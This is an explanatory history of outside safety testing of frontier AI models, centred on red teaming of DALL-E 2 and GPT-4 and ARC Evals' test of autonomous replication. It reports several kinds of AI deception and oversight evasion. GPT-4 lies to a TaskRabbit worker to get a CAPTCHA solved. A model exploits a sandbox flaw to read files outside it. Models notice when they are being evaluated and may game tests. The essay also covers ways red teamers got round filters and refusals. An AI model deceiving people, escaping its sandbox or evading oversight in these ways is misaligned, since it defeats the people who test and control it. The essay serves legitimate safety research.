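# Third-party testing of frontier AI models, from ARC Evals and GPT-4 to an industry norm

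## Testing a model before release: the practice and the actors

In third-party testing of frontier AI models, people outside an AI company examine a new model, or the company's case for its safety, usually before the public can use it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. The practice took its present form in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 after a small nonprofit team, ARC Evals, had tested whether the model could act dangerously on its own. By December 2026, six American companies had promised the White House they would hire external auditors.

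### Developers and testers

Three developers account for most of this history. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Each has published a policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. These policies are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

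The best-known outside tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It began as ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes ran inside the Alignment Research Center, and changed its name when it left in December 2023. METR specialises in dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It usually tests whether a model can act for long stretches without human help. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three evaluated Chinese models without the developers' involvement. None of the fifteen covers a Gemini model.

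Apollo Research, founded in May 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test was part of the outside evidence on OpenAI's GPT-5. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for studying how models behave. The British and American governments also test models, Britain through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was originally the US AI Safety Institute.

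### From checkpoint to release

A developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They also make variants. The most important one for testers is the "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones, and so shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Once a version seems good enough, staff start using it in their own work. The versions the company might release are tested during this internal use or after it. The company then decides whether to release the model, and to whom.

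These steps were unusually visible for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Because early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems without human help. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it for cyber risk, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, and their results fed into the overall risk assessment. Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. It attributes that decision to the cyber capabilities it saw in its own testing and says its scaling policy did not require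 it.

Outsiders can begin testing a model before its training ends. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that it gave outside testers of GPT-4o snapshots from different stages of training over several months. For its later model o3, it supplied early checkpoints as well as launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

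The next opportunity to test comes before staff begin to use the model, and outside testing at this stage has been rare. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before launch, like crash-testing a car, suits a product whose main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can do damage while it is still inside the company. A thief can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), an employee can misuse it, or the model itself might sabotage the research it is helping with. Withdrawing a model from sale stops customers from misusing it, but thieves can still steal the weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considers the pre-launch test necessary, but not sufficient.

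Outsiders have mostly worked on that later test, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently they often got only the final checkpoint. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers had days to do their work, when they used to have weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model, with usage caps that ruled out large or thorough tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models were also learning to notice when someone was evaluating them. This ability, known in the field as evaluation awareness, weakens any test of conduct, since a model that behaves well during a test may behave differently in use.

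After launch, anyone can test the public product, with or without the developer's approval, as METR did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some developers also invite reports of flaws. Through its *Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI may reward researchers who report a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that the company can fix. Getting the model to be rude does not qualify. Developers can still fix flaws found at this stage, but the model is already public.

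### Inside staff, directed outsiders and third parties

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its staff have the deepest access and know the models best, but they also work for the company that wants to sell them.

Developers then bring in outsiders to test the model under their direction, usually through external red teaming, in which participants probe it for harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that the company defines the scope, selects the participants, decides which models they see and sets the format of their reports. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. Anthropic also uses crowd workers from data-work platforms for some of its adversarial testing.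 Outside testers can find problems that employees would miss, such as a harmful answer in a language nobody on staff speaks, but the developer still decides what they are asked to test.

A third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model, or of its developer's safety claims, by a body outside the developer. In the fullest version, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about what the model can do. OpenAI also counts outside reviews of a developer's methods as third-party evaluation. When it was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training. Few organisations outside the big labs could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed outside assessors its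 procedure and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

The boundary between directed work and independent evaluation is not always clear. OpenAI's third category is "probing" by subject-matter experts. For GPT-5, a panel of experts tried out biological scenarios they had devised on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. Because OpenAI chose the experts and the question, this looks closer to directed work than to independent evaluation. Payment and publication terms blur the boundary further. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors regardless of the result, though some decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits. Assessors who work with OpenAI before a release sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and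 approves what they publish.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish "evaluation" from "audit", terms that writers on the subject often use interchangeably. Evaluating means measuring or analysing a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verifying means confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance, either that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They propose four levels of assurance for such audits and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level.

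### The system card

The public learns about these tests mostly from the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers dangerous capabilities, cyber skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary performance. Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report, which assesses the danger from all its models together, taking its safeguards into account. Each system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment.

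Outside testers' findings take up a small part of such a document. In its September card, Anthropic reported that METR's tests were consistent with the company's own judgement that the risk from automated AI research remained low. It also disclosed that an external partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this useful evidence, but the incident's low severity rating is the company's own. Readers can get the tester's own account only if the tester publishes separately, as METR did for GPT-5 and Apollo did for OpenAI's o1.

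### Why outsiders, and to what effect

The case for outside testing starts from a conflict of interest. A developer competes on capability and speed but must also judge whether its own product is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. The public cannot check the developer's judgment, because much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for good reason, and outside readers generally cannot tell the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. ARC Evals argued in 2023 that if a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it."

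OpenAI says it wants outside assessors to validate its safety claims and guard against blind spots, and that it hopes to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. Outside testing can provide a check on a company's safety claims without building trust, and vice versa.

Leverage is a tester's power to make a developer delay, change, stop or disclose something it otherwise would not have. Legitimacy is acceptance by the public or by governments that a developer's conduct is proper, and a developer can gain it from a tester's name whether or not the test changed anything. If an evaluator finds a hole in a model's safeguards and the developer closes it before launch, the evaluator had leverage, provided the developer would otherwise have released the model with the hole. If an evaluator gets a few days, finds little, and is named in the system card, the developer gains some credibility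 without changing its plans. One test can provide both leverage and legitimacy. Leverage can also be invisible, because a developer that expects outside review may fix a problem before the reviewer arrives.

There is some evidence that testers have leverage in this sense. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements" in its systems. Such fixes burden a developer much less than a delayed or cancelled launch. When the magazine Asterisk asked ARC Evals in 2023 at what point it might tell a lab not to release a model, the team said it was still working out how that would go (*Crash Testing GPT-4*). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that even evaluators working inside a company may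 achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions.

Outside testing could become a norm, meaning that most developers do it, expect it of one another and have to explain when they skip it, even if testers had no say over releases. So the central question is whether outside testers gained power over what developers do or mainly lent them credibility.

### Chronology

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after ARC Evals has tested it.
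- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them. One is to let outside experts test models before release.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and sets up the institute that becomes UK AISI. For the summit, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration of a model deceiving its user under pressure.
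- December 2023: ARC Evals leaves the Alignment Research Center and becomes METR.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies from several countries sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- February to March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report.
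- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) sign a voluntary White House accord. Its steps include an "independent external auditor", as reported by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. Under one of them, six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months. The terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
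- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, among them 31 December for hiring an external auditor. The pledges stay voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, notes Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

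## Expert red teams for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

Outside testing at OpenAI started with red teaming. A red team adopts an attacker's point of view and looks for weaknesses in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. The practice came to AI from the military and from computer security, according to *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). External red teams are outsiders whom a company recruits and briefs for this work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by the company's staff, dates OpenAI's use of external red teams from the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-3, an earlier text model, OpenAI had made only a preliminary risk assessment.

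### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 turns a written description into a picture. In February 2022, about two months before the first users got access, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). By contrast, OpenAI had let vetted companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox's reporter in 2021 that maybe future models should be handled differently.

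The red team found a gap in the defences against sexually explicit images. A filter that looks for forbidden words can miss a "visual synonym", an innocent phrase for something that looks the same in an image, such as "red liquid" for blood. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. If OpenAI's own staff would have missed the gap, the outside testers had some influence over the filter, though not over the launch.

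They also advised OpenAI on the launch, and one of their main suggestions, which OpenAI followed, was to admit only trusted users at first. Around 400 people got access, a mix of employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, and none of them could use the system commercially. Restricting access was a bigger concession than improving a filter would have been. It is hard to know how much credit the red team deserves, because OpenAI had also restricted GPT-3 at first and might have staged this release anyway.

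The restriction was short-lived. On 18 May 2022, OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that it would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and in July it opened a beta version. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research and later the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Vox that some of the company's researchers had been keen to release the model because they saw others catching up.

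OpenAI kept changing the system during the preview, partly in response to what early users did with it. It tuned the text filters, and VICE's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reported that the company lifted its ban on sharing realistic faces after adding two safeguards against deepfakes. OpenAI also changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter", which specify neither race nor gender, so that the images would show a wider range of people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that after this change, users were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

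OpenAI knew about that last problem, bias, and disclosed it when it went ahead with the preview. Its document on the model's risks included stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Its researchers had tried to protect women by filtering sexual content out of the training data, but found that the model then drew fewer women overall.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education, healthcare and AI alignment. OpenAI counted ARC Evals' test of autonomous action as part of the same effort. In the system card published with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many had advanced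 degrees or industry experience. It thought its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 rather than the finished product. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, had minimal safeguards, and later versions had safeguards that were still in development. The experts found the raw model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, too awkward to use. OpenAI's staff ran their own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

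The cybersecurity specialists reported that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks from them. The results on weapons proliferation were more worrying. Experts in that field put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 made the research faster, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers tended to contain more mistakes. They tested what the model could do, and OpenAI notes that they did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse it.

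One tester connected GPT-4 to tools including a literature search, a molecule database and a program that checks whether a supplier sells a compound. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find similar chemicals that were for sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, for reasons OpenAI could not establish. A fixed list of chemistry questions would not have revealed this risk, because it came from combining the model with other software, which someone had to think of doing.

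OpenAI used the red teamers' findings fairly directly in training. It pooled prompts they had written with prompts from ordinary users and prompts generated by a model, and GPT-4 answered them during training. A second instance of GPT-4 then used a written rubric to classify each answer as a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe and useful reply. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for giving useful replies to harmless ones. To keep it from refusing too much, OpenAI also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but acceptable ones, and trained GPT-4 to answer those.

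In one example from the system card, an expert wrote a prompt that looked like a request for comments on a draft. The expert presented the draft as describing a new way to make a dangerous chemical at home with simple ingredients, written without technical terms so that anyone could follow it. GPT-4-early continued the text with steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI removed before publication. The launch version apologised and declined to give information on making harmful substances. Between the two versions, OpenAI had collected extra training data on this sort of request.

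OpenAI acknowledges that it chose its examples by hand, so one success is weak evidence about how the model behaves in general. But it also published failures. When someone asked for an antisemitic sentence that Twitter would not remove, GPT-4-early suggested euphemisms, and the launch version wrote a polite antisemitic sentence. Across its tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure measures the combined effect of all the safety training, and how much of it came from the experts' work is unknown.

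OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how releasing GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce the pressure to race, as would launching it with less publicity than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not take the additional six-month delay.

The card thanks 41 testers by name and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement" of OpenAI's policies or its plans for deployment. The disclaimer protected the testers, since a page of respected names at the end of a safety document can easily look like approval.

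### The Red Teaming Network and the written method

In September 2023 OpenAI announced the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would no longer have to recruit again before each major launch. It wanted people from about thirty fields, including steganography (hiding messages) and child safety, and did not require experience with AI. OpenAI would choose whom to call on for each project and pay them for their time, which might be as little as five hours a year. Members would sign confidentiality agreements, and their work might stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits, not a substitute for them.

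A year later the white paper set out how a campaign runs. Staff begin with threat modelling, working out who might use the model to harm whom, and how. They use this to choose the areas to test and the people to test them, and the outside experts can then broaden or refine the focus. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, though some findings will be out of date by launch, while testing a version close to release shows whether the safeguards hold. Testers usually record each finding in a set format, with the prompt, the model's output, a category, a severity rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating.

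After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They also try to turn the examples into automated tests to rerun on later models. Red teamers got past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, and obtained sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images suited to misinformation. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many similar prompts from theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. Red teamers had also noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, so OpenAI tested whether one model could disguise a message that another could read.

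Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of red teaming. A campaign describes a model at one moment, and the company may change the model afterwards. The work is expensive and can harm people who spend their days with disturbing material. Testers who also do research or run businesses get a head start on others. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The paper also lists "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits of red teaming, so OpenAI's staff expected the practice to lend credibility as well as find faults.

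### Red teaming and evaluation

OpenAI has acknowledged using the term "red teaming" loosely. In its call for members of the network, it noted that the term had come to cover everything from exploring what a model can do to automated attacks by other models, and that it was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published cases and called the activity ill-structured.

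Evaluators and red teamers differ most clearly in the questions they ask. An evaluator fixes a question in advance, such as whether a model can complete a certain set of tasks without help, and gets a result to compare with a threshold or with the next model's result. A red teamer asks what could go wrong and collects examples. One bad example proves that a model can misbehave, but fifty experts finding nothing proves much less, because nobody settled beforehand how hard they should look or what would count as passing. Ahmad and colleagues concede this limitation when they write that red teaming needs to be paired with "externally specified thresholds".

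Red teaming for OpenAI also differs from third-party evaluation in who decides what to test. OpenAI's red teamers follow the company's instructions, and its job notice for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* assigns an employee to shape the questions, scenarios and success criteria for tests of biological misuse. A third-party evaluator chooses its own questions and can put the same ones to a competitor's model.

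These two differences usually go together, but not always. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on its image generator, lists red teaming and external evaluation separately. The outside groups designed their own methods and wrote their reports independently of the company, but some of their work was unstructured red teaming, without a fixed question. Because they controlled the methods and the reports, that work still counts as third-party evaluation as far as independence is concerned.

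Testing by a paid expert is harder to classify when the expert finds something serious. Suppose a virologist joins OpenAI's network, signs the confidentiality agreement and, after six hours of testing, discovers that the model gives real help with something lethal. She does not work for OpenAI and may know more about the subject than anyone who does, which are reasons to call her work a third-party evaluation. Her fee does not rule that out, since Google DeepMind also paid the Imagen testers, and neither does the agreement, since OpenAI's independent assessors also sign one.

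But OpenAI chose her and the area she tested. She gives the company a prompt, an answer and a severity rating, and its staff decide what the result means, whether to fix it and whether to delay the launch. Her work is therefore red teaming, however serious the flaw. It would be an evaluation if she had chosen the question and the method herself and reached her own conclusion about the model.

She might still change more than an evaluator would. The visual-synonym finding led to a fix before launch, and plenty of careful evaluations change nothing. But she has no recourse if the company disagrees with her. Feffer and colleagues observe that outside teams often have no power to carry out the remedies they favour. Secrecy makes this worse. She has a good reason to keep quiet at first, because others could copy a published attack, but that reason weakens once OpenAI has fixed the flaw, and her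 agreement may have no end date. If OpenAI decides instead that the risk is tolerable, the public may never learn that an expert disagreed.

Later evaluators benefited a good deal from these red teams. OpenAI had grown used to showing unreleased models to outsiders, and had learned that a chemist or a security specialist could find things its own staff would not. It had also made accounts of outside testing a regular part of its system cards, as in those for GPT-4, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1. But the red teamers had no right to publish, so they set no precedent for one. OpenAI wrote up their findings and picked the examples, and even its later independent assessors needed its approval to publish.

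## Dangerous-capability evaluation: ARC Evals and GPT-4

Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 looked for any risks in their own field. ARC Evals tested only whether the model could get money and computing power, copy itself to new servers and keep running without human help. Like any dangerous-capability evaluation, the test did not examine whether the model would actually do these things.

### Why test ability before intention

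The argument for testing ability rests on two premises, that causing a particular harm takes particular abilities and that the model lacks at least one of them. If both are true, the model can't cause that harm, so its aims and those of its users matter much less. For example, a model that can't rent a server can't spread across rented servers, even if its training went badly.

Beth Barnes, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI before leading ARC Evals, explained to Asterisk why tests of a model's intentions are hard to rely on. A future model might be able to destroy a civilisation yet profess love for humanity in every test. Testers can try far fewer prompts than the public, so they may miss the one that triggers something terrible. The model may also detect that it is being tested and give the answers that will get it deployed. Testers don't have to resolve these problems if they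 can show that the model is too weak to do the damage.

The weak premise is that the model lacks the ability, because a tester never observes an inability directly. She sees the model fail at a task with certain prompts and tools, and it might have succeeded with a better prompt. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. Anyone who tested it in its first months would probably have underestimated it without knowing.

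The premise that a harm requires certain abilities has a smaller gap. The model may not need all of them itself, because a user, a hired worker or a tool released later could supply the rest.

Evaluators can compensate by building in a margin of safety, and ARC Evals did so in two ways. It set tasks that were easier than the dangerous activity itself, so that a model that failed them was presumably some distance from being dangerous. It also helped the model past its mistakes to see whether it would then succeed.

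### How the test worked

ARC Evals was looking for an ability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) break it into four parts in the team's fuller report on this work, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The model would have to make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money into computing power; install itself on new machines and improve itself there; and notice when a plan was failing and try another. Once many copies of a model are running outside anyone's control, the damage they could do becomes much harder to limit. The definition does not require the model to break out of its developer's computers, because a thief might steal the weights instead.

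Barnes's threshold for danger was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. This makes the test more cautious, because it ignores the chance that somebody would notice and shut the model down.

GPT-4 by itself only produces text. ARC Evals connected it to a simple program, known as scaffolding, that let it run code on a cloud server, reason in writing before it acted, and delegate subtasks to new copies of itself. The model's instructions described this setup and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down.

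The researchers first asked GPT-4 for plans, such as how to earn money or copy itself to a new server, and judged whether the plans could work. Then they tested whether it could carry out the individual steps. The model gave a command, a researcher ran it on a real server and added the output to the prompt, and the model gave its next command. GPT-4 had no good way to use the web, so a person stood in for the browser and clicked on or described whatever the model asked for. Barnes thought this made little difference to the conclusions because she was confident that working browsing tools were close. By the time she spoke to Asterisk in June 2023, they had arrived as plug-ins.

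When GPT-4 got stuck, the researchers checked how close it was to succeeding. Sometimes they had it produce several options and picked the most promising. Sometimes they corrected a mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model then succeeded or had a deeper problem with its reasoning. A model that fails even with this help is more likely to lack the ability, but the help works only for mistakes that the researchers notice and know how to fix.

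The tasks included hiding traces on GPT-4's current server, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and running a phishing attack, which tricks someone into handing over a password. The researchers simulated parts of the harmful steps. The phishing targets were volunteers or staff playing a role, and in some cases the researchers told GPT-4 that an illegal step had worked, to see whether it could continue sensibly.

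### The TaskRabbit worker

In by far the best-known task, ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could use TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep automated programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker and asked for help. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. ARC Evals had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

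The episode shows that GPT-4 could recognise when the truth would hinder a task and write a lie convincing enough for a person to act on. That ability is dangerous, and the lie was the model's own, since a researcher only copied its words into the chat. But the goal of seeking power came from GPT-4's instructions, and the model could not act on the internet alone, because a member of staff passed on every message and could have stopped. OpenAI chose this one conversation as an illustration, and it does not show how often the model would lie.

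It was also a small part of what replication would require. In the fuller study, an overseer ended one browsing session when the agent ran into a CAPTCHA. The agent tried other approaches but still did not complete its task.

### What ARC Evals found

ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown "in the wild". OpenAI reported this in the model's system card, along with several limits of the tests. ARC Evals had worked with early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them, or train them further on examples of the behaviour it was looking for. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas were among the things that had limited the earlier versions.

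OpenAI also wrote that ARC Evals would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" of these abilities in the released model. It published that sentence on the day it launched GPT-4, so it did not make the launch wait for such a judgement. An alarming result from an early version might still have delayed the launch.

Kinniment and colleagues later tested four agents, each combining a model with a scaffolding program. One used Anthropic's Claude, one used an early version of GPT-4 from the red-teaming period, and two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had made available on 14 March 2023. ARC Evals did therefore eventually test a released version, but only after its release. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The easiest task was finding a password in a set of files. Among the hardest were phishing a particular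 student and retraining a small open model to handle longer texts.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run that the report describes at length, the target was a real Harvard student who had consented. The agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name and based its personalised email on that person. Barnes had noticed a similar problem in the earlier tests, where GPT-4 could list the steps of a phishing campaign but would send the email before building the fake website it was supposed to link to.

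GPT-4 also refused about ten times during that run. The overseers rewrote refusals as promises to plan the task and let the model continue from there, which usually stopped further refusals. They did this to test what the model could do, which refusals would have hidden. The edits also showed that changing a single sentence could get around the safety training of the time.

Kinniment and colleagues chose the 12 tasks to be easier than replication, and were fairly confident that any agent capable of replicating in messy real conditions would solve most or all of them. Since their agents failed the harder ones, they concluded that these agents were far from the threshold. That inference is reasonable for the four agents tested, but the report states in bold type that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because someone else could fine-tune the same model or build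 better scaffolding. The results gave even less assurance about the next generation of models. If a developer trained one with 100 times the effective computing power, the team thought the model would need further tests during training.

### The objections of 2023

Readers of the system card soon argued about the test on an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. Some thought ARC Evals had been reckless to give a new and possibly dangerous model access to cloud servers and members of the public to see what it would do. One critic compared this to testing whether a new strain of Ebola can cause a pandemic by spraying it around an airport.

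Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that the test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than the deployment OpenAI was already planning. He thought the larger danger was that people would underestimate a model and come to harm as a result. Barnes described the supervision, and the team published a longer account on 17 March, METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). A researcher oversaw the model's actions and would intervene before anything unsafe happened. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's staff and some customers had been using GPT-4 with less supervision before ARC Evals got it. ARC Evals also never had the weights, so GPT-4 could not have copied them to another server.

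This seems a good answer for GPT-4, but it depends on a comparison that becomes less favourable if evaluators test a model before anyone else uses it or train it to be more dangerous than its developer would. Christiano called fine-tuning a riskier approach and expected ARC to say more publicly about the trade-offs. Barnes told Asterisk that her team might in some cases be "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness". The team was setting up a safety oversight board, which it would have to persuade before running experiments. It also hoped to use harmless stand-ins, such as by training a model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning and checking whether a lab's safety training removed them.

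The treatment of the TaskRabbit worker is harder to defend, because the worker had not agreed to take part and was lied to. Barnes explained that the researcher would have taken over the conversation if GPT-4 had written anything likely to upset or frustrate the worker. Shevlane and colleagues mention the episode in their discussion of harm during testing. Their extreme case is a badly run replication test in which the model actually replicates itself.

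Other critics doubted that the exercise was serious. One commenter thought it was pointless because OpenAI had released a more capable version than the one ARC Evals tested, and another suspected a public relations gesture. Christiano conceded much of this, saying he did not think the evaluations yet provided convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities. He saw them mainly as practice in running such tests and in building organisations able to run them. On that view, the result should have added very little credibility to GPT-4's launch.

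One commenter regretted that OpenAI had not let ARC Evals fine-tune the model, and argued that the result meant much less without it. Christiano agreed that this might be the most important omission, and Barnes did not dispute the point. Her team had instead looked for mistakes that they thought fine-tuning would remove and corrected them by hand. She called some of these methods "hacks" and hoped to replace them with real fine-tuning.

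### From one test to company policy

The idea spread quickly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks partly by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, the ability to build new AI systems and "self-proliferation", which is close to what ARC Evals had tested.

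Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls on misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations, which separately test what a model tends to do. They expected that evidence to be the hardest to get.

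The paper proposed a much larger role for outside testers than ARC Evals had played. Developers would test weaker models before a big training run, test again at intervals during training, and delay or pause the run if the results were bad enough. Industry standards or regulation could guarantee outsiders a minimum amount of time with a model before release. In a mature system, a developer might need approval from an external auditor or regulator to go ahead with a risky training run, and ARC Evals had no comparable power.

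Shevlane and colleagues warned that people might put too much faith in a passed test and release a dangerous model. They suggested that auditors keep some tests private, because developers might train a model to pass, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests. They also warned that publishing the results could reveal to competitors how far ahead a company was and encourage them to rush.

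Developers began to write these ideas into their own policies the same year. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Anthropic also adapted ARC Evals' threat of autonomous replication and adaptation. Its version, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tests whether a model can make "meaningful progress" towards gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and surviving without human help. This version puts more weight on attacking and deceiving people, and it may be easier to meet because ARC Evals' definition required a model to manage every part of replication and adaptation on its own.

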